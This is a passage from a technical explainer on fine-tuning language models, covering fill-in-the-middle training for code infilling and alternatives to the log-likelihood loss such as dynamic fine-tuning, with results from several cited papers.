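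Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in several ways and tested it on two tasks with long inputs. In MRCR, the model must find one particular item among many similar ones in a long conversation, and in GraphWalks it must follow links through a long list of connections.

| Training data | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Search tasks, ordinary SFT with results masked | 42.2 | 57.9 |
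| Search tasks, rearranged | 58.3 | 44.8 |
| Database tasks, rearranged | 56.4 | 75.5 |
| Search, coding and database tasks, rearranged | 68.3 | 77.5 |

Ordinary SFT on search tasks made the model worse on both tests, which is a good reason to measure long-input skills after training an agent. Su and colleagues take the second row as confirmation that masking leaves a gap, but they did not train a model on the same tasks with the tool results included in the loss, so the mask may not be the cause. Rearranging the search tasks lowered the GraphWalks score even further, which suggests that the kind of data matters at least as much as the mask.

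The full mixture of 10,802 rearranged examples improved both scores substantially. But neither test involves tools, and every rearranged example trains the model to answer without a call. Anyone who adds such examples to an agent's training data should check that the agent still looks up information missing from its context.

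## Training models to fill gaps in code

Programmers often type with code both above and below the cursor. A model trained only to continue text can't use the code below. Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training solves this by rearranging the training text, without changing the network or the loss formula.

### Moving the middle to the end

Take this three-line function:

```python
def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
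    return total / len(values)
```

Suppose the second line is the gap. A program cuts the text into a prefix (the first line), a middle (the second) and a suffix (the third), then moves the middle to the end. Special tokens separate the parts. The two common orders are prefix-suffix-middle (PSM) and suffix-prefix-middle (SPM).

| Order | Training sequence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | line 1, line 2, line 3, end token |
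| PSM | prefix marker, line 1, suffix marker, line 3, middle marker, line 2, end token |
| SPM | prefix marker, suffix marker, line 3, middle marker, line 1, line 2, end token |

The causal mask still limits each prediction to the tokens before it in the sequence, but those tokens now include line 3. Without line 3, a model might give "total" a probability of 0.05 at the start of line 2, because the variable could have any name. With line 3, which returns `total / len(values)`, the probability might be 0.80. The token's NLL falls from 3.00 to 0.22, so ordinary training teaches the model to use the later text.

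If $p$, $m$ and $s$ are the prefix, middle and suffix, the chain rule allows either order:

$$\log P(p) + \log P(m \mid p) + \log P(s \mid p, m) = \log P(p) + \log P(s \mid p) + \log P(m \mid p, s).$$

An editor needs the last term on the right. When the model is in use, the editor sends everything up to the middle marker in the PSM order, and the model writes the missing line. The end token marks where the generated text joins the suffix. If the model doesn't stop there, it may write the `return` line a second time.

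### Learning to fill gaps early or late

This form of the method comes from *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team trained models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code or ordinary text. In half of the runs, they rearranged 50 percent of the documents, a proportion called the fill-in-the-middle (FIM) rate. The rearranged data did not raise the loss on ordinary text or lower scores on standard tests.

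They kept the loss on all three parts, whereas the usual SFT mask would keep it only on the middle. Preliminary experiments suggested that this was crucial for preserving ordinary prediction. Each part is a third of the document on average, so at a 90 percent FIM rate, training only on the middle would remove about 60 percent of all tokens from the loss. Including the markers in the loss made no difference, but the end token always had to be included.

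The team then compared six FIM rates from 0 to 100 percent. Ordinary prediction did not get noticeably worse at rates up to 90 percent, but it did at 100 percent. Higher rates also improved infilling. Raising the rate from 50 to 90 percent increased success at filling a random gap from 37.9 to 42.0 percent in the SPM order.

The test loss on rearranged text barely reflected this improvement. The team had chosen 50 percent for its main models because early experiments, which measured only loss, suggested that a higher rate would add almost nothing. Cutting documents after dividing the training data into sequences, rather than before, keeps all three parts in the same sequence. This change also clearly raised success rates while lowering the loss by only about 0.001 per token. One possible reason is that a single wrong token or a missed end token can make a program fail but hardly changes the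 average loss.

Adding the skill after pre-training took much more training. Bavarian and colleagues fine-tuned a model pre-trained on 100 billion tokens without FIM, using 16 combinations of four learning rates (10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the pre-training rate), two FIM rates (50 and 90 percent) and two amounts of data (25 and 50 billion tokens). Only one combination matched a model that had used FIM from the start. It used the full learning rate, a 90 percent FIM rate and 50 billion tokens, half as much data as pre-training.

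The researchers suggest that rearranged text looks ordinary locally but requires a different pattern of attention across the document. To fill the gap, the model must combine the end of the prefix with the start of the suffix, which may be far apart in the sequence. Ordinary pre-training may fix the model's attention patterns so firmly that only long training with large updates can change them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

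A typical SFT run uses a low learning rate, which puts it in the least favourable part of that grid. Smaller amounts of FIM training still gave the OpenAI models some infilling ability, but anyone who needs a strong infilling model should start from one pre-trained with FIM.

### Rates, orders and cuts

Later developers have mostly used lower rates. Gong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code*, note that StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder were trained at rates no higher than 50 percent, and that DeepSeek-Coder's report describes a significant drop in performance above that. *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on its 8-billion-parameter coding models, gives a rate of 50 percent for most of pre-training and 10 percent for the final phase.

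The choice of order has a smaller effect. Bavarian and colleagues split their FIM data equally between the two orders, and the resulting models did slightly better with SPM. In that order the middle directly follows the prefix, so the model can continue from where the prefix stops. SPM also saves computation while someone types, because new characters change only the prefix and the model can reuse its earlier computation for the suffix. However, a model trained on SPM alone filled only 2.3 percent of single-line gaps correctly when prompted in the PSM order.

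ByteDance also found SPM slightly better and used it alone. *Seed-Coder* suggests that attention favours the two ends of the input, which in SPM are the start of the suffix and the end of the prefix, the places next to the gap. Seed-Coder's markers differ from those in the table above, with the suffix marker first and the middle marker between the prefix and the middle. Two models that both use SPM may therefore need different prompts, so the model's own documentation is the safest source for the layout.

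The cuts matter too. Bavarian and colleagues tried cutting at random characters, between random tokens and between random lines.

| Cuts in training | Single-line gaps | Multi-line gaps | Random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between lines | 58.6 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| Between tokens | 54.8 | 24.2 | 10.2 |
| At any character | 55.7 | 25.0 | 32.1 |

Models trained on text cut only between lines scored a few points higher when the gaps were whole lines but failed almost completely on random gaps. Only training on text cut at arbitrary characters teaches a model to continue from part of a token, which it must do when someone requests a completion after typing `tot`.

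Random cuts can also split words, leaving the model to fill in odd fragments such as `al = sum(val`. Gong and colleagues instead use a parser to build a syntax tree, which divides code into nested units such as expressions, statements and functions. They then remove one complete unit or several neighbouring ones. In the example, the gap might be `sum(values)` or the whole second line.

Three 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 500 billion tokens each. Two of them used fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training, which was applied to 70 percent of the code. The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks test ordinary code writing. SAFIM tests infilling for three kinds of gaps: blocks of an algorithm, control-flow conditions and calls to software libraries.

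| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | SAFIM, blocks | SAFIM, conditions | SAFIM, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FIM | 15.9 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 48.1 |
| Random cuts | 11.6 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 36.1 | 56.1 |
| Mostly syntax-tree cuts | 15.9 | 35.3 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 60.3 |

The drops from random cuts in the first two columns amount to 7 of 164 problems and 11 of 371. These could be chance, so they do not clearly contradict the finding that FIM is harmless at rates up to 90 percent. At 8 billion parameters, syntax-tree cuts again beat random ones on all these tests, but there was no matching model without FIM. The evidence that syntax-tree cuts work better than random ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that random cuts do harm. A tenth of the FIM examples still used random cuts, because without them the model would fail when a gap starts in an unusual place.

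Gap filling may also help models that work as coding agents. A function call resembles an agent's tool call, since code elsewhere computes a result and the following lines use it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built on this similarity in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*. They removed whole functions from Python files, choosing ones that were complex but possible to infer from the surrounding code. The training target was a written rationale followed by the function, both produced by Gemini 3 Flash.

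Their models trained on 2.6 billion tokens of this data before ordinary SFT on agent tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, scores rose from 15.0 to 17.8 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2 to 29.2 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one. Each score varied by about 1.5 points between evaluation runs. The comparison models skipped the extra stage, so the gains include any benefit from training on more code and on a stronger model's reasoning.

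Models were worse at following instructions straight after the infilling stage, so Wang and colleagues did not evaluate them at that point. The opposite effect, in which instruction tuning makes models worse at infilling, is better documented.

### What instruction tuning does to infilling

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base coding models with the instruct versions their developers fine-tuned to follow requests. Both versions received the same FIM markers. The table gives scores on SAFIM, which has 17,720 problems in four programming languages, and on ClassEval-Infilling, where the model must reproduce one missing line exactly.

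| Model | SAFIM, base | SAFIM, instruct | ClassEval, base | ClassEval, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 39.6 | 40.2 | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 62.9 | 55.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.7 | 57.4 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.5 | 26.8 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.3 | 23.6 | 78.3 | 77.5 |
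| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.3 | 11.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 |

On SAFIM, the largest model in each family lost the most. The smallest Qwen model was an exception, gaining slightly on SAFIM and rising from 43.4 to 61.9 percent on single-line gaps in HumanEval problems. DeepSeek-Coder 33B also improved a little on the HumanEval test. The HumanEval results for the two smaller DeepSeek models are unusable because the paper's tables conflict. One table shows the 1.3-billion-parameter model losing 38 points after instruction tuning, while another shows it solving more problems.

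Instruction tuning did improve a related skill, continuing a function from a written description with no suffix. Every instruct version scored higher than its base version on this task. On BigCodeBench, for instance, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 54.6 as a base model and 59.9 after instruction tuning.

The developers' instruction data is not public, so Chang and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on about 185,000 public examples. The base model averaged 66.1 over three infilling tests, and the checkpoints from the second of two training stages averaged 64.6, a much smaller drop than in most of the released models. However, SAFIM scores swung between 37.4 and 50.9 from one checkpoint to another. These swings look more like changes in how the model formats or ends its output than like the model losing and regaining knowledge, although the experiment doesn't test this.

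### How much of the loss is format?

The DeepSeek results support the same conclusion. The 33-billion-parameter model lost 53 points on SAFIM but less than half a point on filling in single missing lines, so it could still use a suffix.

Chang and colleagues sorted 50 failures from each model on each test by cause. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on SAFIM, unnecessary code accounted for 10 percent of the base model's failures and 58 percent of the instruct model's. The instruct model failed 76 percent of the problems, so unnecessary code accounted for failures on about 44 percent of all problems. If trimming could repair all of these answers, the instruct model's score would rise from 24 to 68 percent, above the base model's 60. Many would probably still be wrong after trimming, but unnecessary code is common enough to explain the instruct model's entire drop from the base model's score.

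Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, measured what trimming recovers. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder instruct models in plain English to fill gaps, then scored the raw output and a version trimmed by fixed rules. They also fine-tuned both base and instruct models on about a million infilling examples, made by having another model split Python functions into three parts. These are the averages for the 32-billion-parameter models:

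| Model | HumanEval gaps, raw | HumanEval gaps, trimmed | SAFIM (Python), raw | SAFIM (Python), trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, as released | 42.8 | 52.2 | 10.2 | 30.2 |
| Base, tuned on infilling | 68.6 | 68.1 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruct, tuned on infilling | 69.6 | 69.4 | 48.2 | 49.3 |

Trimming the released model's output made up about a third of the difference between its score and the tuned instruct model's untrimmed score on HumanEval, and about half on SAFIM. After fine-tuning, trimming led to little change in scores on average, but its effect depended on the type of gap. It lowered the tuned instruct model's score on single-line gaps from 94.8 to 91.4, partly because the rule kept only one line even when a longer answer was correct. It raised the score on random gaps from 37.6 to 48.0, because the model still repeated some of the text around the gap.

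This fine-tuning took only 5,000 updates with 256 examples each, and results got worse after roughly one pass over the data. It needed far less training than teaching FIM late to a model that has never learned it, because Qwen2.5-Coder had already learned FIM in pre-training. Ahmad and colleagues were restoring the skill and adapting it to a new prompt.

The prompt format matters as much as trimming does. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct scored 57.4 on SAFIM when Chang and colleagues prompted it with FIM markers. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) got 38.5 from the same model with plain-English prompts and 54.4 when they asked for an edit. The two teams averaged the test's parts differently, but their scores for the base model agree at about 70. A better prompt therefore recovers more than half of the drop from 70 to 38.5 without any training. The other 13 to 16 points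 could be a real loss of skill, a remaining problem with stopping, or both.

An earlier method trained models to judge when to stop. In *Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024), Ding and colleagues had models predict both the next token and the fraction of the middle that remained. If the middle has eight tokens and the model has written two, the target is 0.75. Next-token loss doesn't explicitly train the model to plan that far ahead, but predicting this fraction requires it to estimate where the text will join the suffix. The team reported relative improvements of up to 24 percent on infilling tests. The extra prediction is needed only in training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

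### Adding an instruction to the FIM format

The code around a gap often doesn't show what the programmer wants. For example, it may not indicate that the missing code should ignore negative numbers. If the programmer adds a request saying so, a base model may treat it as just another comment. An instruct model can interpret the request but may fill the gap badly.

*Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth part, an instruction, to the FIM sequence. A program finds a specially marked comment, removes it from the code and places its text after an instruction marker. As in ordinary SFT, the loss covers only the text the model has to write, which here is the middle.

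Computing the loss only on the middle is less risky here than in pre-training, because the model already predicts ordinary code well and the run is short. The researchers reused a very rare token from the existing vocabulary as the marker, since adding a new one could have disturbed the model's output layer. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on about 123,000 code samples in which GPT-4.1 had described one to three missing lines.

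The table compares this method with the base models, which received the instruction as a comment at the end of the prefix. The first test has 312 gaps in short functions, and the second has 256 gaps in real projects. For each model, the table gives the best position for the instruction, which is before the suffix for DeepSeek-Coder and after it for Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Model and test | Base, with instruction | New format, with instruction | Base, without | New format, without |
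|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, functions | 84.6 | 93.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, projects | 10.9 | 21.1 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, functions | 91.0 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, projects | 18.4 | 20.3 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Scores for infilling without instructions did not fall, and DeepSeek-Coder's rose by 8 or 9 points, so part of that model's gain may come from extra training on filling gaps. Qwen solved only five more problems on projects with instructions.

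The position of the instruction mattered greatly for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder. With the instruction before the prefix, it scored 78.2 on functions, well below its base version, and without an instruction it fell to 60.3. A possible reason is that the sequence no longer starts as it did in pre-training, but the same change did not cause this problem in DeepSeek-Coder.

Separating the instruction from the code also helped. When the researchers trained on the same instructions written as ordinary comments, scores on functions fell below the base models', to 79.0 for DeepSeek-Coder and 88.5 for Qwen. The advantage was smaller on 100 instructions that developers had left in their code as notes to themselves. Similarity to the code the developers later wrote was 45.1 for the base Qwen model, 50.9 after training on comments and 52.9 after training with instructions in a separate section.

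Sun and colleagues also rewrote instructions so that they contradicted the surrounding code. DeepSeek-Coder followed 54 percent of them before training and 81 percent afterwards. The increase helps programmers who give such instructions deliberately, but mistaken or outdated instructions will do more harm.

### Replacing lines instead of inserting them

FIM can only insert text. If the last line of the example mistakenly says `len(value)`, the model can't correct it, and no second line that a programmer would normally write makes the function work. Zhang and colleagues train models to make a small edit instead. The prompt contains the code with a comment marking the gap. The model first copies the lines to be changed, then writes their replacement, which can both fill the gap and correct `value`. An editor finds the copied lines in the file and swaps in the new ones.

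This format suits chat models because it is an ordinary response to a request, and pre-training data already contains many code changes in similar form. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder base models on 20,000 such edits and 60,000 general coding instructions. In the table, the base model uses FIM markers, the released instruct model answers plain-English prompts, and the tuned model writes edits. All three models have 32 billion parameters. The first three tests count exact matches with the original code, while ExecRepoBench and most of SAFIM run the completed code.

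| Test | Base | Released instruct | Tuned on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCodeEval | 57.1 | 23.4 | 57.6 |
| RepoEval | 51.6 | 31.1 | 54.4 |
| CrossCodeLongEval | 36.8 | 20.4 | 37.1 |
| ExecRepoBench | 25.7 | 43.6 | 61.6 |
| SAFIM | 70.0 | 38.5 | 69.9 |

The paper states that the tuned model beats the base model on all five tests, but in its own figures the tuned model scores slightly lower on every part of SAFIM. Matching the base model is still a good result for a model that also follows instructions. The large gain on ExecRepoBench is harder to interpret, because the released instruct model also beat the base model there, which it didn't do on the other tests.

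To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers rewrote the same 20,000 examples as three kinds of plain-English infilling request. Models trained on these requests did worse at completion and lost some general coding ability, which the edit format preserved. Even without special training, most chat models did better when asked for an edit, but the benefit was small for some stronger ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, scored 72.0 on SAFIM with plain-English prompts and 74.4 with edits, so the format may matter less for current models than for Qwen2.5-Coder.

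The team also introduced errors into the five lines around each gap and asked the model to correct them. FIM scored zero because it can't change those lines, while the tuned model produced the exact original code in 33 percent of cases. Copying lines before replacing them adds tokens to the output, but response time was almost the same as with FIM. The smallest models, such as the one with 0.5 billion parameters, struggled with the edit format. FIM markers are therefore still the better choice for a small, fast autocomplete model, while edits suit a larger chat model that must also repair the code around the cursor.

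## Replacing the log-likelihood loss

Masks and weights set how much each token counts, but every counted token still contributes its NLL. Some researchers want to change the NLL formula itself because, as described in the first section, it pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, even when these are mistakes or just one of several good wordings.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that the classical arguments for NLL assume a model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and often trains on responses thousands of tokens long in which only the final answer has to be right.

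### A family of losses

Li and colleagues study losses of the form

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1 - p^a}{a},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. When $a$ is close to 0, $p^a$ is approximately $1 + a \log p$, so the loss approaches $-\log p$, which is NLL. At $a = 1$ it is $1 - p$, the loss that Lu and colleagues used for tool outputs. This is the chance that a token sampled from the model would differ from the one in the example. Papers often write this loss as $-p$, because the constant has no effect on training.

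The derivative of $f_a$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{a-1}$, and softmax gives $\partial p / \partial z_y = p(1-p)$ for the correct token's logit. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial z_y} = -p^a (1 - p).$$

The gradients on the other logits shrink by the same factor, so each loss in the family is NLL with every token's update multiplied by $p^a$. The table gives the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit. The last column shows thresholded NLL, which drops tokens with a probability below a limit, here 0.2.

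| Probability of correct token | NLL | $a = 0.5$ | $1 - p$ | $a = 10$ | Thresholded NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 0.01 |

NLL and $1 - p$ have nearly the same gradient when the target token's probability is 0.9, but at 0.01 the gradient of NLL is 100 times larger. Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, puts even more of the training weight on unlikely tokens than NLL does.

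These losses also lead to different models when the data contain several continuations of the same text. If token $i$ follows with frequency $q_i$, NLL is lowest at $p_i = q_i$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the minimum is at $p_i \propto q_i^{1/(1-a)}$, and for $a \ge 1$ it is reached by putting all the probability on the most frequent token. If 60 percent of answers begin with "Lima" and 40 percent with "The", the optimal probability for "Lima" is 0.60 under NLL, 0.69 at $a = 0.5$ and 1 under $1 - p$. The $1 - p$ loss therefore discourages a model from copying occasional mistakes, but also from varying its answers.

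### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the $1 - p$ loss from reinforcement learning. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of response $y$ and $r$ is the reward, RL follows the policy gradient, an average over responses sampled from the model:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

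SFT has a single given response $y^*$, but its gradient can take the same form:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \right].$$

The two sides are equal because the model samples $y^*$ with probability $\pi(y^* \mid x)$, which cancels the divisor. SFT therefore looks like RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else, except that it divides each reward by the response's probability. Wu and colleagues blame this division for large, unstable updates and poor generalisation.

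Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies by the probability to cancel the division. The probability of a whole response is too small to be a usable weight. For 400 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, it is around $10^{-39}$. DFT therefore applies the correction to each token separately:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t.$$

Here sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats $p_t$ as a fixed number. The gradient of one term is

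$$-p\, \nabla \log p = -p \cdot \frac{\nabla p}{p} = -\nabla p,$$

which is exactly the gradient of $-p$. In PyTorch the change takes one extra line:

```python
p = torch.exp(-token_losses).detach()
loss = (p * token_losses * mask).sum() / counted
```

Without `detach()`, the loss would be $-p \log p$. When $p$ is below about 0.37, this loss falls as $p$ falls, so training would make those target tokens even less likely.

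The derivation shows where the factor comes from, but it isn't evidence that the new loss generalises better. RL rewards complete responses that the model wrote, whereas DFT still trains on fixed examples, predicting each token from a correct prefix.

In experiments, however, DFT did better than NLL. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of mathematics problems, and DFT beat NLL on average for all five. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3 percent on five mathematics tests before fine-tuning, 23.6 after NLL and 37.2 after DFT. On AIME 2024, NLL lowered the model's score from 6.7 to 2.5 percent, while DFT raised it to 8.6.

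### Where each loss wins

Li and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment and added domains that the models knew less well, including medicine and word puzzles. They measured familiarity as the mean probability that a model assigned to the tokens of the training responses before fine-tuning. The puzzles, which the models are unlikely to have seen in pre-training, show a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The mathematics and medicine scores are averages over several tests, and the puzzle scores count exact answers.

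| Domain and model | Mean probability | Before training | NLL | $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.8 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

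Thresholded NLL did about as well as $1 - p$ in mathematics, scoring 38.2 with the Qwen model and 10.3 with Llama. NLL's weakness there seems to come from the unlikely tokens, since dropping them was enough to remove it.

On the puzzles, training with the $1 - p$ loss lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for partial similarity to the right answer from 44.9 to 10.2, while NLL raised it to 82.5. A likelier cause than the small size of the updates is how they are balanced across tokens. Under $1 - p$, a token with a probability of 0.30 gets 21 times the gradient of one at 0.01, so the few tokens the model can already guess dominate the update. Small updates are probably not the cause because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients.

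Results from other tests are mostly consistent with this. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was already strong at coding, averaged 74.7 on four coding tests with NLL and 77.8 with $1 - p$. In seven languages with little training text, such as Wolof and Telugu, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.1 with NLL and 11.5 with $1 - p$. In general instruction tuning, a judge preferred the $1 - p$ model to the NLL model in 41 percent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50 percent at 7 billion and 58 percent at 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute this to model size, but they also lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 for the smallest model to 0.000001 for the largest.

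The sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, may explain part of the contrast between domains. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for mathematics, which samples from the model's own probabilities, and 0 for medicine and the puzzles, which always takes the most probable token. A loss that concentrates probability on likely tokens makes random sampling errors rarer, which helps only in mathematics because there is no random sampling at 0. Testing the mathematics models at both temperatures would show how much of their gain comes from this.

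One of the team's own experiments also suggests that much of the gain is sharpening. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 10 percent of tokens to which it already assigned the highest probabilities gave the largest improvement with every loss they tried. Those probabilities were presumably close to 1, so the training can hardly have added knowledge and would mainly have made the model more consistent in what it already tended to write.

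### Mistakes in the data

Even with a strong model, $1 - p$ can be the worse loss. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions with four options. The model answered 82 percent of them correctly before fine-tuning. With the original labels, it reached 95.0 percent with NLL and 93.4 percent with $1 - p$. After they changed some of the labels, it scored 27.0 percent with NLL and 91.6 percent with $1 - p$.

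The first result is the opposite of what we would expect from familiarity, and the second fits the idea that $1 - p$ ignores minority mistakes. But a drop to 27 percent, which is close to guessing, is surprisingly large for noise the paper calls small. A model that merely matched the frequencies in lightly corrupted data would still rank the right answer first.

The paper's mathematical analysis, which rests on strongly simplified assumptions, supports the role of noise. It compares how much the first small update under each loss reduces the model's error. For a model with no knowledge of the task, NLL does better unless nearly all the labels are wrong. For a strong model, NLL still does better when the labels are clean, and $1 - p$ does better only if the share of training tokens that differ from the true ones exceeds some threshold. The analysis allows only one true token at each position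 and treats any other wording as an error, so even a correct worked solution can contain many tokens that count as wrong.

### Simple and complex traces

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, which also tested incorrect traces, Yu and colleagues found a case where the $1 - p$ loss performed poorly even though the model was familiar with the subject. They compared it with NLL on three sets of mathematics solutions. The simple set came from NuminaMath-CoT, the collection Wu and Li used, and averaged 426 tokens per solution. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium set with its reasoning mode off and the complex set with it on, and these averaged 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

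| Model | Simple, NLL | Simple, $1 - p$ | Medium, NLL | Medium, $1 - p$ | Complex, NLL | Complex, $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

On the simple set, $1 - p$ beat NLL by 9 to 15 points. On the medium set its lead was at most 1.3 points, and on the complex set it trailed NLL by 5 to 29 points. Every model did best when trained with NLL on complex traces.

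The large gains in the earlier papers may therefore be due as much to NuminaMath-CoT as to the loss. Training with NLL on the simple set left Qwen2.5-7B where it started, at about 20 percent, and made Llama worse. Every model gained more from switching to the medium traces with NLL than from switching to $1 - p$ on the simple set. Qwen2.5-7B gained 19.3 points from the first change and 14.0 from the second. Part of the benefit of the medium traces may come from longer training, since Yu and colleagues made three passes over them and only one over the simple set.

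The sets also differ in who wrote them, so length and complexity aren't the only possible causes of the reversal. The researchers used the same learning rate for both losses without tuning it for either, and a different rate might narrow some of the gaps.

Their results also show a drop in variety. On the medium set, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 69.6 percent of problems at least once in 16 attempts after training with NLL, but only 62.5 percent after training with $1 - p$, about the same as before training. Qwen2.5-7B had a similar gap, 68.1 percent against 61.0. For the other two models, the two losses gave results within about a point of each other. Anyone who plans to follow SFT with RL, or to sample many attempts and select one, should therefore measure pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy.

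### Rare but decisive tokens

Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the role of unlikely tokens. They argue that most of these tokens in a short solution are noise, and NLL overfits to them. In a long trace, many are words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the reasoning changes direction. The $1 - p$ loss hardly trains the model to produce these words, so the chain of reasoning becomes incoherent.

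A comparison of traces from two teachers by Li, Xi and colleagues independently supports the first part of this explanation, that such words start out unlikely. Before fine-tuning, the loss on words that open a new step averaged 3.5 in the DeepSeek-R1 traces and 4.1 in the gpt-oss traces, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.03 and 0.02. At a probability of 0.03, NLL gives a push of 0.97 and the $1 - p$ loss gives a push of 0.03. A threshold of 0.2 would remove a typical word of this kind from the loss.

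The claim that these words are decisive is an interpretation. "Perhaps" may be unlikely only because "Maybe" would have worked equally well. In the comparison of teachers, removing the traces with the most changes of direction also improved the students, so learning more of these words doesn't always help.

The lengths of the models' answers only partly fit the explanation. After training on complex traces with $1 - p$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 29,200 tokens per answer on average, compared with 13,800 after NLL, and Llama wrote 20,900, compared with 12,500. But Qwen3-4B-Base wrote only 6,200, compared with 12,200 after NLL, so it hadn't lost the ability to stop.

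Failure to stop may explain most of the accuracy drop for Qwen2.5-7B, which was the largest of any model. Its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 32,300 tokens, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a length limit. The closing tag appears only once in a trace of 9,000 tokens, and if its probability starts low, training with $1 - p$ barely raises it. Yu and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the explanations. One could use NLL for only the closing tag and end token, then for the transition words as well, with $1 - p$ for all other tokens.

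Yu and colleagues point out in their survey of reasoning SFT that probability alone can't show whether an unlikely token is an important step or noise. Some of the methods they describe also use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is high, an unlikely token may be one of many acceptable continuations. If entropy is low, the model has instead put most of its probability on a few other tokens. One method gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in low-entropy predictions, on the view that they carry the most important corrections. These tokens could also be errors in the data, so the method depends on clean examples.

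### Preserving variety

Other replacements for NLL try to keep the model from settling on the few responses it has seen, which *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a significant limitation of NLL on small datasets. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, can degrade the output. The bonus pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is near zero, and NLL has no term to counteract it for tokens absent from the data. In the paper's example, a model trained with the bonus put nonsensical tokens into a reply to a greeting.

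The paper's alternative, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), compares the example with outputs from a softened version of the model's own distribution and moves probability from the latter to the former. In theory, its best solution flattens the data distribution:

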